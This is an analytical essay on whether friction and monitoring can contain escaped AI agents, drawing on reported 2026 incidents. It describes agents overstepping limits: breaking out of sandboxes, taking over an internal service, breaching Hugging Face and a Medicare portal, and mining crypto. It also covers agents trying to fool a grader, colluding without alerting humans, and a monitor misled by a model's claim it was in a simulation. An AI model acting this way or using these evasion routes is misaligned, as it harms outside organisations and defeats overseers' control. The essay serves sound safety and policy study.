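In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report, published that August, calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

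OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym in which an agent has to break into a program by using one specified flaw. Of the 898 tasks, 198 remained unsolved by any model after many attempts, and some of these were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck started looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they all installed software through the same internal service, Artifactory, and found that they could leave messages there. Of the tasks they discussed in these messages, 93% came from the unsolved 198. Running more copies hadn't solved those tasks, and the copies that failed tended to look for ways to cheat through the same service.

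OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May, during a training run. In early July, it found that agents had taken control of Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, which erased the message board. By 8 July, the agents had got around the new restrictions, reached the internet and started again. Three hours after the first message on what became the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

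Most of the agents that joined the attack were trying to find data at Hugging Face that might reveal how ExploitGym would score them. On 10 July one agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and posted them on the board. Others tried to open their own accounts. Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server, and OpenAI says it has seen no sign that any agent succeeded. The agents didn't need new accounts, however, because they had the exposed credentials.

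Early on Saturday 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal confidential data. Another agent repeated this and posted the method, and hundreds stopped their other work to join in. That afternoon, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to having administrator access to several groups of machines. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but think an outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

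People at both companies had noticed parts of this, some of them weeks before the attack.

| Date | Who noticed | What they noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring | Suspicious network scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
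| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Artifactory had crashed under the agents' traffic, and agents had administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and resumed testing on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face | An intruder in its systems | It cut off access, and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring | Unusual activity connected with Artifactory | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs within six hours |
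| 20 July | Both companies | Their investigations had turned up some of the same credentials | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July |

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the message board in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

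### How numbers helped the agents

The agents spread methods very quickly. About 20% of those on the board were taking part in the attack when the dataset trick was confirmed, and the share soon passed 90%. Any stuck agent could continue from the point the most successful one had reached.

They also learned from failures that a single agent wouldn't have survived. Some agents, often those with little running time left, volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own task. One tried an action that might crash it permanently and was never heard from again. Within ten minutes, the others were warning everyone not to repeat it. In the cloud company example, an alarm that stops only one copy similarly does the group little harm, and the other copies may learn from it what to avoid.

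No agent informed on the others. In a human gang of 700, if each member had an independent 1% chance of going to the police, somebody almost certainly would. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that thought of alerting a human, but none tried to. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part, but another reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This case does not support defenders' hope that one copy in a large group will give the others away.

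### How numbers exposed them

The agents' traffic crashed Artifactory on 4 July and led responders to the administrator-level break-in. A single agent could have used the service for weeks without overloading it.

The attack on Hugging Face also left a great deal of evidence. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, grouped into some 6,280 clusters. Most of the actions failed, according to Hugging Face's account as reported by Fortune (2026). According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models were already sorting its security alerts, and the connection between several signals revealed the intruders.

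So much evidence can also slow defenders down. Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoys. The commercial models it first tried blocked its requests because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of model access in their six days.

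The copies' habits made them easy to link afterwards. Agents began their messages with the same two letters so that they would appear at the top of a list. OpenAI searched its ExploitGym transcripts for those letters next to the name of the storage area and found 1,196 matches. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their writers and concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

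The agents also shared a mistake. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks without doing the task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, so they could have simply submitted the answers. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days on ways to fool one, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. Having more copies added a lot of work on fooling the grader but little independent doubt about whether it existed.

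### What the case leaves open

The agents bought no compute and did not try to set themselves up outside OpenAI. They took over a workspace that somebody had rented from Modal, a cloud company, and used it to run commands and reach the internet more freely, but their models kept running on OpenAI's processors. Failed attempts cost them no money, so an escaped agent that had to pay its own bills would probably make far fewer attempts.

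A misaligned agent might also hide better than the agents Wijk and colleagues studied, which reasoned very often about how to get past automated checks but only rarely about how to avoid being noticed by people. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, and as far as the researchers could tell, all of these were small tests. Agents that set out to deceive human investigators might not use a common prefix or keep a shared archive. The investigators also had the agents' written reasoning, while a bank would have only application forms, payments and login records.

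There is also no comparison between the group and a single agent given the same total running time. Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-lived agent probably could not have done some of what the group did. They add that it's difficult to say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

A group of cloud companies could test this by letting researchers send each company the same number of account applications in one of four ways. In the first, one agent would apply repeatedly, stopping if the company caught it. In the other three, many agents would apply at once: copies that can't communicate, copies that share notes, and agents built on different models that also share notes. The staff who handle alerts wouldn't know which applications were part of the test. Researchers would count the accounts still working after a day and after a month, how many others the staff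 found from the first one they caught, and how many honest customers they suspended by mistake. The test would need dozens of companies, because if 300 copies all fail at the same check, researchers learn little about any other check. If the copies that share notes still held more accounts after a month than the agent working alone, the sceptics would be right about parallel attempts. If they led only on the first day, running in parallel would mainly help agents that can finish their task before anyone responds.

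## Whether delay gives people time to notice and respond

Making new customers wait a week for their machines helps people catch a misaligned agent only if somebody looks for it during that week. Sceptics of such barriers doubt that a capable agent would need to hurry, and the incidents of 2026 give some reason to doubt that anybody would be looking.

### What an agent loses and gains by waiting

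An agent that still runs on its developer's machines may have little time before its run ends or a newer model replaces it. In January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test. By the time the company published an assessment of that incident and three similar ones, it already had Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. A successor may not share its predecessor's goals. Single runs are much shorter, and those in the four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic. An agent with a day left can't postpone anything until next month unless it first leaves itself a way to resume, such as a stolen password or a copy of its notes.

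An escaped agent doesn't face retirement, but it has to pay to keep running. At the 24 dollars a day assumed earlier, waiting 90 days costs 2,160 dollars. The agent can avoid most of that by shutting down for the period, but while it is off it can't earn money, answer a bank's questions or notice that someone has started investigating it.

Waiting also gives people more time to find it. Suppose the agent would succeed with probability $p_0$ if it acted today and $p_1$ if it acted after $t$ days, and that each day brings a chance $h$ of discovery. It gains by waiting only if

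$$p_1(1-h)^t > p_0$$

Whether the agent benefits from waiting depends partly on how hard people search for it. If it has a 1% chance of being discovered each day, it remains undiscovered for 90 days about 40% of the time, so waiting that long is worthwhile only if it makes success about 2.5 times as likely. If the daily chance is 0.1%, the agent remains undiscovered 91% of the time, and waiting only has to make success about 1.1 times as likely.

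Rivals can reduce $p_1$ by using up an opportunity while the agent waits. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates that attackers in 2025 exploited new software flaws an average of seven days before the maker released a fix. If an agent saves a flaw for later, somebody else may use it first and the maker may then fix it. Those rivals could include other misaligned agents.

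Other changes favour an agent that waits. Models may become cheaper to run, and more sellers may accept payments that software starts by itself. Evidence of a break-in also disappears as old logs are deleted. Kutscher describes intruders who hid a program called BRICKSTORM on network equipment for nearly 400 days, while organisations commonly keep their logs for 90. An organisation that finds the intruders after that can no longer see how they got in. An agent that broke in and did nothing for 100 days could gain the same advantage, in which case the delay would hurt the defenders.

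Patient human intruders go unnoticed for longer. In Mandiant's investigations, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases. Spies are also more skilled than most criminals, so patience explains only part of the difference.

The AI incidents of 2026 provide little evidence about whether an agent would wait. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide evidence or evade oversight, and an agent that isn't hiding has little reason to spread its actions over months. An agent with a long-term goal and cheap storage would plausibly be patient, but this remains untested.

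### How long people took

Early in the morning of 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

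OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the break-in.

OpenAI didn't notice for up to 54 of those days, then knew for at least 29 before telling Services Australia. The agency took the last five to read the email, check it and act. Under Schwartau's rule, a barrier would have had to delay the agent for nearly three months.

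The agent ran into repeated blocks on the portal and got round them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. Despite these blocks, Services Australia did not learn of the break-in until OpenAI emailed it.

Anthropic's incidents all happened in security exercises in which a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped once it identified them as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic found these three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and announced them on 30 July 2026. The search missed a set of transcripts, including the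 one from January, which the company found only in August.

The same testing firm, Irregular, ran exercises in which Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular told the developers in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins around 18 September, after a newspaper had reported them. Its head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said the model had stopped in all three instances. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google thought it had no need to announce the break-ins because its safety checks had worked.

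An automatic alarm worked much better for a research team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper on an agent model called ROME, describes how a firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an intruder or a misconfigured network, but the violations kept returning in different training runs. When researchers compared the times of the alerts with their own records, they found that the agent had caused them. Without being instructed to do either, it had diverted processors to mining and opened a reverse tunnel to an outside address, which could let someone there into the network.

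| Case | Time to notice | Time to stop | Time to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal, June 2026 | Up to 54 days | No known intervention; portal offline after 88 days | 84 days to the agency; public later in September |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | About seven months | Nobody intervened; the run lasted 34 hours at most | About eight months |
| Anthropic, three other incidents | Found afterwards in old transcripts | One model stopped itself; nobody interrupted the others | Announced 30 July 2026 |
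| Google, May 2026 | Two to three months at most | Gemini stopped itself, according to Google | About four months |
| Alibaba-affiliated team | Alarm during training; interval not given | Not given; recurred over several runs | Paper of December 2025 |

In the 2026 cases, the developers found out from old records or from a testing firm, long after the agents had finished. Delaying an agent by a few days can't help when detection takes months. With an alarm like the firewall's, the same delay could help a great deal, even allowing for the time the Alibaba-affiliated team lost on the wrong explanation.

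Developers have since tried to speed up detection. Anthropic has new live monitors that can block an action as the model attempts it, and reports that in tests they reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents. In October 2026 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that new monitoring lets staff stop a training run if a model uses the internet in a forbidden way, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Both measures apply to agents on the developer's own machines. They would not cover an escaped agent, and the people able to notice it would work for a cloud company, a bank or a marketplace.

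Human intruders may be a better guide to how those companies would do. The most relevant group in Kutscher's figures is North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities, much as an escaped agent might. They also went unnoticed for a median of 122 days. Across all cases, victims were the first to notice the intruder only 52% of the time, up from 43% in 2024. These figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found, so they probably understate how long a careful intruder can go unnoticed.

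### What slower growth is worth

If the number of an agent's copies doubles every $\tau$ days, one copy becomes $2^{t/\tau}$ copies after $t$ days. With a doubling time of 10 days, one copy becomes eight if nobody notices for 30 days. If barriers increase the doubling time to 20 days, one copy becomes about three over the same period.

Suppose people can shut the copies down without unacceptable harm until there are 64 of them, a number chosen only for illustration. The copies reach that limit after 60 days at the faster rate and after 120 days at the slower one. If somebody notices them on day 30, people have 30 days left to respond in the faster case and 90 in the slower one. In this example, a doubling time twice as long gives people three times as long to respond.

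| Days unnoticed | Copies, doubling every 10 days | Copies, doubling every 20 days | Warning time, faster growth | Warning time, slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (median human intruder) | 2.6 | 1.6 | 46 days | 106 days |
| 30 | 8 | 2.8 | 30 days | 90 days |
| 54 (Medicare portal, at most) | 42 | 6.5 | 6 days | 66 days |
| 122 (median spy) | About 4,700 | 69 | None | None |

Slower growth helps most when the time people take to notice is in the middle of this range. If they notice within two weeks, they have plenty of time to respond at either growth rate, and if they take four months, they are too late at both. An agent would also run out of money or machines long before it reached 4,700 copies, unless its income grew as fast as its number of copies.

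An agent's copies keep multiplying while people decide what to do. OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in for at least 34 days before the portal went offline. Over 34 days, the number of copies would grow about 11-fold if it doubled every 10 days, and about threefold if it doubled every 20 days.

The table treats the date of discovery as fixed, but a larger group is easier to notice. Suppose each copy independently runs a 1% risk per day that somebody notices it. If growth is smooth, the expected number of copies at the moment of discovery is

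$$1 + \frac{\ln 2}{0.01\,\tau}$$

That comes to about eight copies with a 10-day doubling time and between four and five with a 20-day one. Slower growth delays the median discovery from about day 25 to day 35, because there are fewer copies to notice, but people still have half as many extra copies to find. The benefit is smaller than in the table, where the difference in the number of copies grows every day that nobody notices them.

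### A thousand false alarms a day

Alarms go unread partly because nearly all of them are false. Suppose a company receives a million sign-ups a day, ten of them from misaligned agents, and uses a test that catches 99% of these agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Each day the test flags about ten agents and 1,000 honest customers, so about 99 of every 100 alarms are false.

If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alarm, reviewing a day's alarms takes 168 hours, or a day's work for 21 people. A company with ten reviewers can clear 480 alarms a day, so its backlog grows by about 530 a day. After a month the backlog is nearly 16,000 alarms, and a new alarm waits about 33 days for review. The test would have flagged the agent on its first day, but people would not learn of it for about a month. If the company makes new customers wait a week for their machines, the agent would have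 had its machines for more than three weeks by then.

A second check on flagged customers would greatly reduce the number left to review. If it catches 90% of the agents that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers, about nine agents and ten honest customers would remain each day, and reviewing them would take two or three hours of work. Because only about 1,000 people a day would face this check, it could be slower or more intrusive than one applied to a million. This works only if the second check tests for something different from the first.

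After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, with no others as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, or roughly one transcript in 69 million. People couldn't have read 9.2 million transcripts in any useful time, which supports the view that cheap AI labour helps defenders as well as attackers.

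However, the reviewing model can be fooled. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that no one was being harmed. A model that reviews flagged customers for a cloud company could make the same mistake if it gave much weight to a customer's own explanation.

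Services Australia had a small version of the false-alarm problem. OpenAI's email went to an inbox that attracted hoaxes and that staff checked once a day. After confirming the flaw, they rated its impact as low. That may have been fair, since OpenAI had found no sign that the agent reached patient records. But an early sign of something serious can look just as minor, which is why Kutscher recommends treating routine malware alerts as high priority. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access on to another group, and the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A person can't respond in 22 seconds, so companies would have to let software suspend accounts before anyone reviewed the alarm. With a test as good as the one in the example, the software would suspend 1,000 honest customers a day.

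### Who would act on an alarm

News of the break-in took nine days after OpenAI's email to reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. On the ninth day, an official in the responsible minister's office asked whether anyone had involved the institute. Nobody had, because the agency had concentrated on confirming and fixing the flaw. The police didn't investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

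Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* argues that AI incidents don't fit any of the hazard types in the country's crisis framework, which assigns each type a lead minister and a plan. The closest type is a cyber incident, defined as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. An escaped agent renting servers with money it had earned by freelancing might not count as one. The article recommends following China, whose national guidelines set severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response.

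Australia's government moved to close some of these gaps in November 2026, when it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that covers misaligned behaviour as well as attacks by agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that accepting this recommendation created no duty and set no start date. HeadTopics reports that national standards due by the end of the year would prescribe how companies notify the government, but that the deadline for notification was still unclear. It also reports that companies that notify promptly could expect some protection from penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare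 breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator.

Kwon said OpenAI would support a reporting duty in Australia. The company's framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, published in September 2026, puts cases that affect an outside organisation on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible. Tom's Hardware notes that this is for security, since describing a flaw before its owner has repaired it would help other attackers. That is a good reason to delay telling the public, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI took four weeks to tell the owner.

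Organisations can respond slowly to a breach even when the law sets a deadline. Australian law requires organisations to tell the privacy regulator about serious breaches of personal data and gives them 30 days to assess a suspected one. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of the same agency that ran the Medicare portal. The agency reported 165 breaches between 2018–19 and 2024–25, and in 117 cases (71%) it did so at least 50 days after learning of the breach.

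A slow report also delays other companies, which can't search their records for a forged passport until somebody tells them about it. If the agent's copies doubled every 10 days, a 50-day wait would let them multiply 32-fold before that search began. The parliamentary inquiry that heard Kwon wants independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents, which could make developers' reports faster. This would help less against an agent that had already escaped, because the first warning would probably come from a company that doesn't develop AI and might not realise that its customer was a program.

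### Few of these agents were after resources

Most of these agents were looking for data or trying to finish an exercise, so their cases show more about how fast people notice than about how friction affects an agent that needs to support itself. The Medicare agent read files and created a small test file on the server. Gemini got into companies' systems with a guessed password and credentials it had found in public.

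The agent in *Let It Flow* sought money, or at least did work that produces it, by mining cryptocurrency. It already had the processors, so it never had to pass a seller's checks. The paper describes the mining as a side effect of training, not part of a plan to survive.

The case of Mythos 5 was closer to what defenders of friction have in mind. It needed an account to publish its package, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency to buy a number, but failed. It then found a free email service with fewer requirements. The price of a phone number is small compared with an agent's possible earnings, but it was enough to block that one route for an agent with no money. The failed payments were also a warning sign that nobody was monitoring for.

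No agent in these cases had to wait days for a bank or cloud company, or keep an account open for weeks. These cases therefore can't show whether imposing a delay would help people stop more escaped agents. They show only that a delay would not have helped, given the monitoring in place at the time.

Developers could supply part of the missing evidence by publishing, for every incident, when the agent first did something unauthorised, when the first alarm went off, when a person read it, and when the agent stopped. Companies could then set their waiting times to cover the period from the first unauthorised action to when the agent stopped.

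Cloud companies could run drills to test whether a longer wait helps staff catch AI agents. With management's consent, research agents would apply for machines under invented identities, and the company would randomly make some wait a day and others two weeks. The staff who handle alarms wouldn't know which customers were part of the drill. Researchers could also give some agents enough money to run for two days and others enough for three months, to see whether the richer ones spread out their applications and whether staff then caught fewer of them. The main measure would be the share of agents caught before their machines became available. If that share was no higher with a two-week wait than with a one-day wait, the company could drop the longer wait without weakening detection.

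## Whether agents switch to routes without barriers

When Mythos 5 couldn't pay for a phone number, it found an email service that required less and carried on. The sceptics' premise that one open route is enough depends on this kind of switching, called displacement.

Suppose an agent can rent the same machine from any of $m$ suppliers, and supplier $i$ costs it $c_i$ a day, including accounts, forged documents and failed attempts. The agent pays

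$$c = \min(c_1, c_2, \dots, c_m)$$

This is a weakest-link problem, because the agent can switch to whichever route is cheapest. Suppose a large cloud company costs the agent 24 dollars a day and a careless host costs 30. If the cloud company adds checks that cost the agent 4 dollars a day, the agent stays and pays 4 dollars more. If the checks cost 20 dollars a day, the agent moves to the careless host and pays only 6 dollars more, while the cloud company's honest customers still go through all the extra checks.

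The formula assumes that the careless host has enough spare machines. If the agent needs ten machines and the host has only one to spare, the agent pays 30 dollars a day for that machine and 44 dollars a day for each of the other nine. The total is 426 dollars a day, up from 240 dollars before the checks.

So it matters both how many agents switch and how much they get afterwards. If a share $r$ of agents find another route when a barrier blocks theirs, and on average they obtain a share $s$ of the compute they had before, the barrier removes a share

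$$1 - rs$$

of what misaligned agents were using. If 90% of agents switch but end up with only 40% of their former compute, the barrier has still removed 64%. Sceptics usually argue that $r$ is close to one, which is plausible for a capable agent. They need $s$ to be high as well.

### When people switch and when they stop

Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder or riskier to commit. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, 102 of the more than 200 evaluations had looked for side effects, with 574 checks in total. Guerette and Bowers found signs of displacement, where crime moves elsewhere, in 26% of these checks. In 27% they found a diffusion of benefits, where crime also falls in places or among targets the project didn't cover. In the 13 studies with enough data to measure the amount of displacement, it cancelled only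 part of the gain, though criminologists had once widely feared that preventing a crime in one place would only move it elsewhere.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises using these numbers only as a general guide, because many of the studies had designs too weak to give a confident answer. The evaluators also looked for some kinds of switching much more often than others. Only 14% of their checks looked for a switch to different targets, and 5% for a switch to different times. They would probably have missed a burglar who waited six months and then took up card fraud.

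People often give up because switching is a nuisance. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, 43% said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them. Offenders mostly work in areas they know and can't easily judge the risks elsewhere, and some overestimate how far a crackdown reaches. These reasons apply weakly to an agent that can compare a hundred hosting companies in a few minutes, so the 26% is probably too low for AI agents. Offenders also don't switch when the alternatives lack what made the first target attractive. This reason applies better to AI agents, because a host without AI chips can't replace one that has them.

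### Closing services that sell attacks

Booters are a closer comparison. These websites rent out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's connection with traffic until it fails. A month's subscription typically costs 10 to 20 dollars. Police have repeatedly closed booters, and researchers can count the attacks before and after the closures.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) modelled weekly counts of a common type of attack from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and school holidays. It found five significant drops, which coincided with police action, court cases or the closure of a market. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used four sets of attack records to study two later waves of seizures.

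| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016: a large hacking forum closes its booter market | 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| December 2017: a court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS | 24% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| April 2018: police close Webstresser | 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| October 2018: a sentencing over the Mirai botnet, and other actions | 40% | 8 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
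| December 2018: the FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests | 32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| December 2022: the FBI seizes 49 web addresses | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most | Vu and colleagues |
| May 2023: police seize 13 more | No significant fall | None | Vu and colleagues |

Vu and colleagues treat the drop in attacks in December 2022 as an upper limit on the effect of the seizures, because nobody could assign the seizures at random and attacks often decline around Christmas anyway.

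The longest fall followed the closure of a forum section where booters advertised. The closure didn't shut down any booter, but customers of many different booters had found them through that section. This fits the idea of a chokepoint better than the closure of Webstresser, a single large booter, because new booters began to appear within a couple of weeks of Webstresser's closure.

The 2022 seizures took half of the working booters offline. Of the 48 that police targeted, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, but the replacement sites drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. That drop overstates the operation's effect, because the total number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters took over the business or that users moved to other services and methods.

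Nine of the 11 booters hit in the second wave of takedowns had already survived the first. All 11 returned, half of them within 42 hours, and fewer now registered their web addresses with American companies. Vu and colleagues think takedowns may mainly drive out weakly committed operators. An agent that needs compute to keep running is unlikely to be weakly committed, so the second wave may be the better guide to how it would respond.

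Payment barriers also worked partly because people didn't bother to get around them. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of customers who had paid the booter vDOS by PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. But vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators. An agent that can already use a cryptocurrency wallet would find switching much easier than those customers did.

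British police also tried to make customers distrust any alternatives they found. Before the 2022 seizures, they set up fake booters (sites that sell denial-of-service attacks), which let visitors register and then showed them a warning. These sites drew about 7,000 visits over two months, although interest faded quickly. Decoy cloud servers would likewise make it hard for an agent to know which alternatives to trust, and searching faster alone wouldn't solve that problem.

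### Can agents use the alternatives?

In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench*, a set of tests for part of this. The benchmark breaks self-replication into steps such as obtaining a model's weights, getting money or compute, and keeping a copy running. It has 20 task families, with 86 individual tasks by one AISI count and 65 by another. Where possible, the agents dealt with simulated banks and cloud companies.

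AISI tested seven models. The best one had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families, but in only nine on the hardest versions. Models could navigate a cloud company's website, choose a machine of the right size and send cryptocurrency. They persuaded some simulated people to give them money. Every model failed the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching identity document for an invented person. AISI concluded that such agents would face significant barriers in the ordinary financial system unless a human helped them.

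Better image generators came out after the tests, and AISI predicted that later models would do substantially better.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 confirms rapid progress overall on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and compute and worse at setting up copies and keeping them running. The report gives no separate score for the identity check, and an average of 60% doesn't imply that any model passed it. A model could score zero on one of the 11 evaluations and still average 60% by scoring 66% on the rest.

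So the agents' complete failure in early 2025 is no longer good evidence that identity checks stop AI agents, and the later average doesn't show that the checks have stopped working. AISI also used a simple check, whereas a real bank can compare a document with official records or ask the applicant to appear live. Either measure could stop an agent that has a convincing picture, but an agent that pays a real person to apply would get past both.

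RepliBench also scores each step separately. AISI points out that an agent might pass every step and still fail to put them together. Separate scores don't show what an agent does after a refusal, either. An agent that fails the bank's check but can send cryptocurrency could try paying that way instead, if it can find a seller who accepts it.

### What the less guarded routes still require

If a bank or a large cloud company turns an agent away, the agent has several other ways to get compute. Each avoids a particular check but still involves somebody who could refuse the agent or notice it.

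| Route | What the agent avoids | Who could still stop or notice it | What limits the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute sold for cryptocurrency | The bank's identity check | The seller, and exchanges that swap coins for ordinary money | How much compute such sellers have, and what else they ask |
| Decentralised hosting, where many owners rent out their own machines | One company's sign-up rules | The machines' owners, and whoever runs the matching service | Scattered machines may be too small or too slowly connected for a large model |
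| Stolen cloud credentials | Every check at sign-up | The customer who gets the bill, and the cloud company | How long the theft goes unnoticed |
| A hired person | Checks on identity and liveness | The helper, and every company the helper deals with | The helper's fee, honesty and fear of prosecution |

Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents to depend on sellers who take cryptocurrency. If only a few of these sellers are large, they become chokepoints themselves, and a regulator could ask them to make the same checks that banks already make.

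The July attack on Hugging Face showed that agents will use other people's credentials when sign-ups fail. But how long an agent can keep using stolen compute depends on how much it takes. Suppose a company spends 50,000 dollars a month on cloud services. An agent that adds 24 dollars a day raises the bill by about 1.4%, which the company may never notice. The large model from the earlier example needs 64 chips. At an assumed 2 dollars an hour per chip, it would add 3,072 dollars a day and nearly triple the bill, which the company would presumably investigate.

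By hiring people, an agent could exploit a gap in the rules as well as in the checks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, points out that identity and money-laundering rules assume a human account holder. When an agent controls a wallet, the customer might be the person who deployed the agent or the company that supplies its model. *SoK* proposes that the deployer pass the identity check and that the company running the payment infrastructure monitor for laundering. That would work for an honest business. But if an escaped agent paid someone to pose as its deployer, the bank would check that person's genuine passport and still give the agent use of an account, leaving only payment monitoring to catch it.

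An agent might also get compute without going through a seller. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tests whether models can break into machines and copy themselves onto them. Only the machine's owner could then notice the copy and remove it.

An agent that has no copy of its own weights depends on its model provider whichever route in the table it takes, which makes the provider a chokepoint for all of them. The agent could escape this dependence by switching to an open model, which anyone can download. AISI, citing outside data, put open models four to eight months behind closed ones in late 2025. An agent that switched would therefore lose some ability, but perhaps not enough to stop it.

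### What obstacles did to AISI's agents

In July 2026 AISI saw agents get round a series of obstacles on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks over 122 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The public can't buy the models in this configuration.

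In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project, apparently to solve its challenge.

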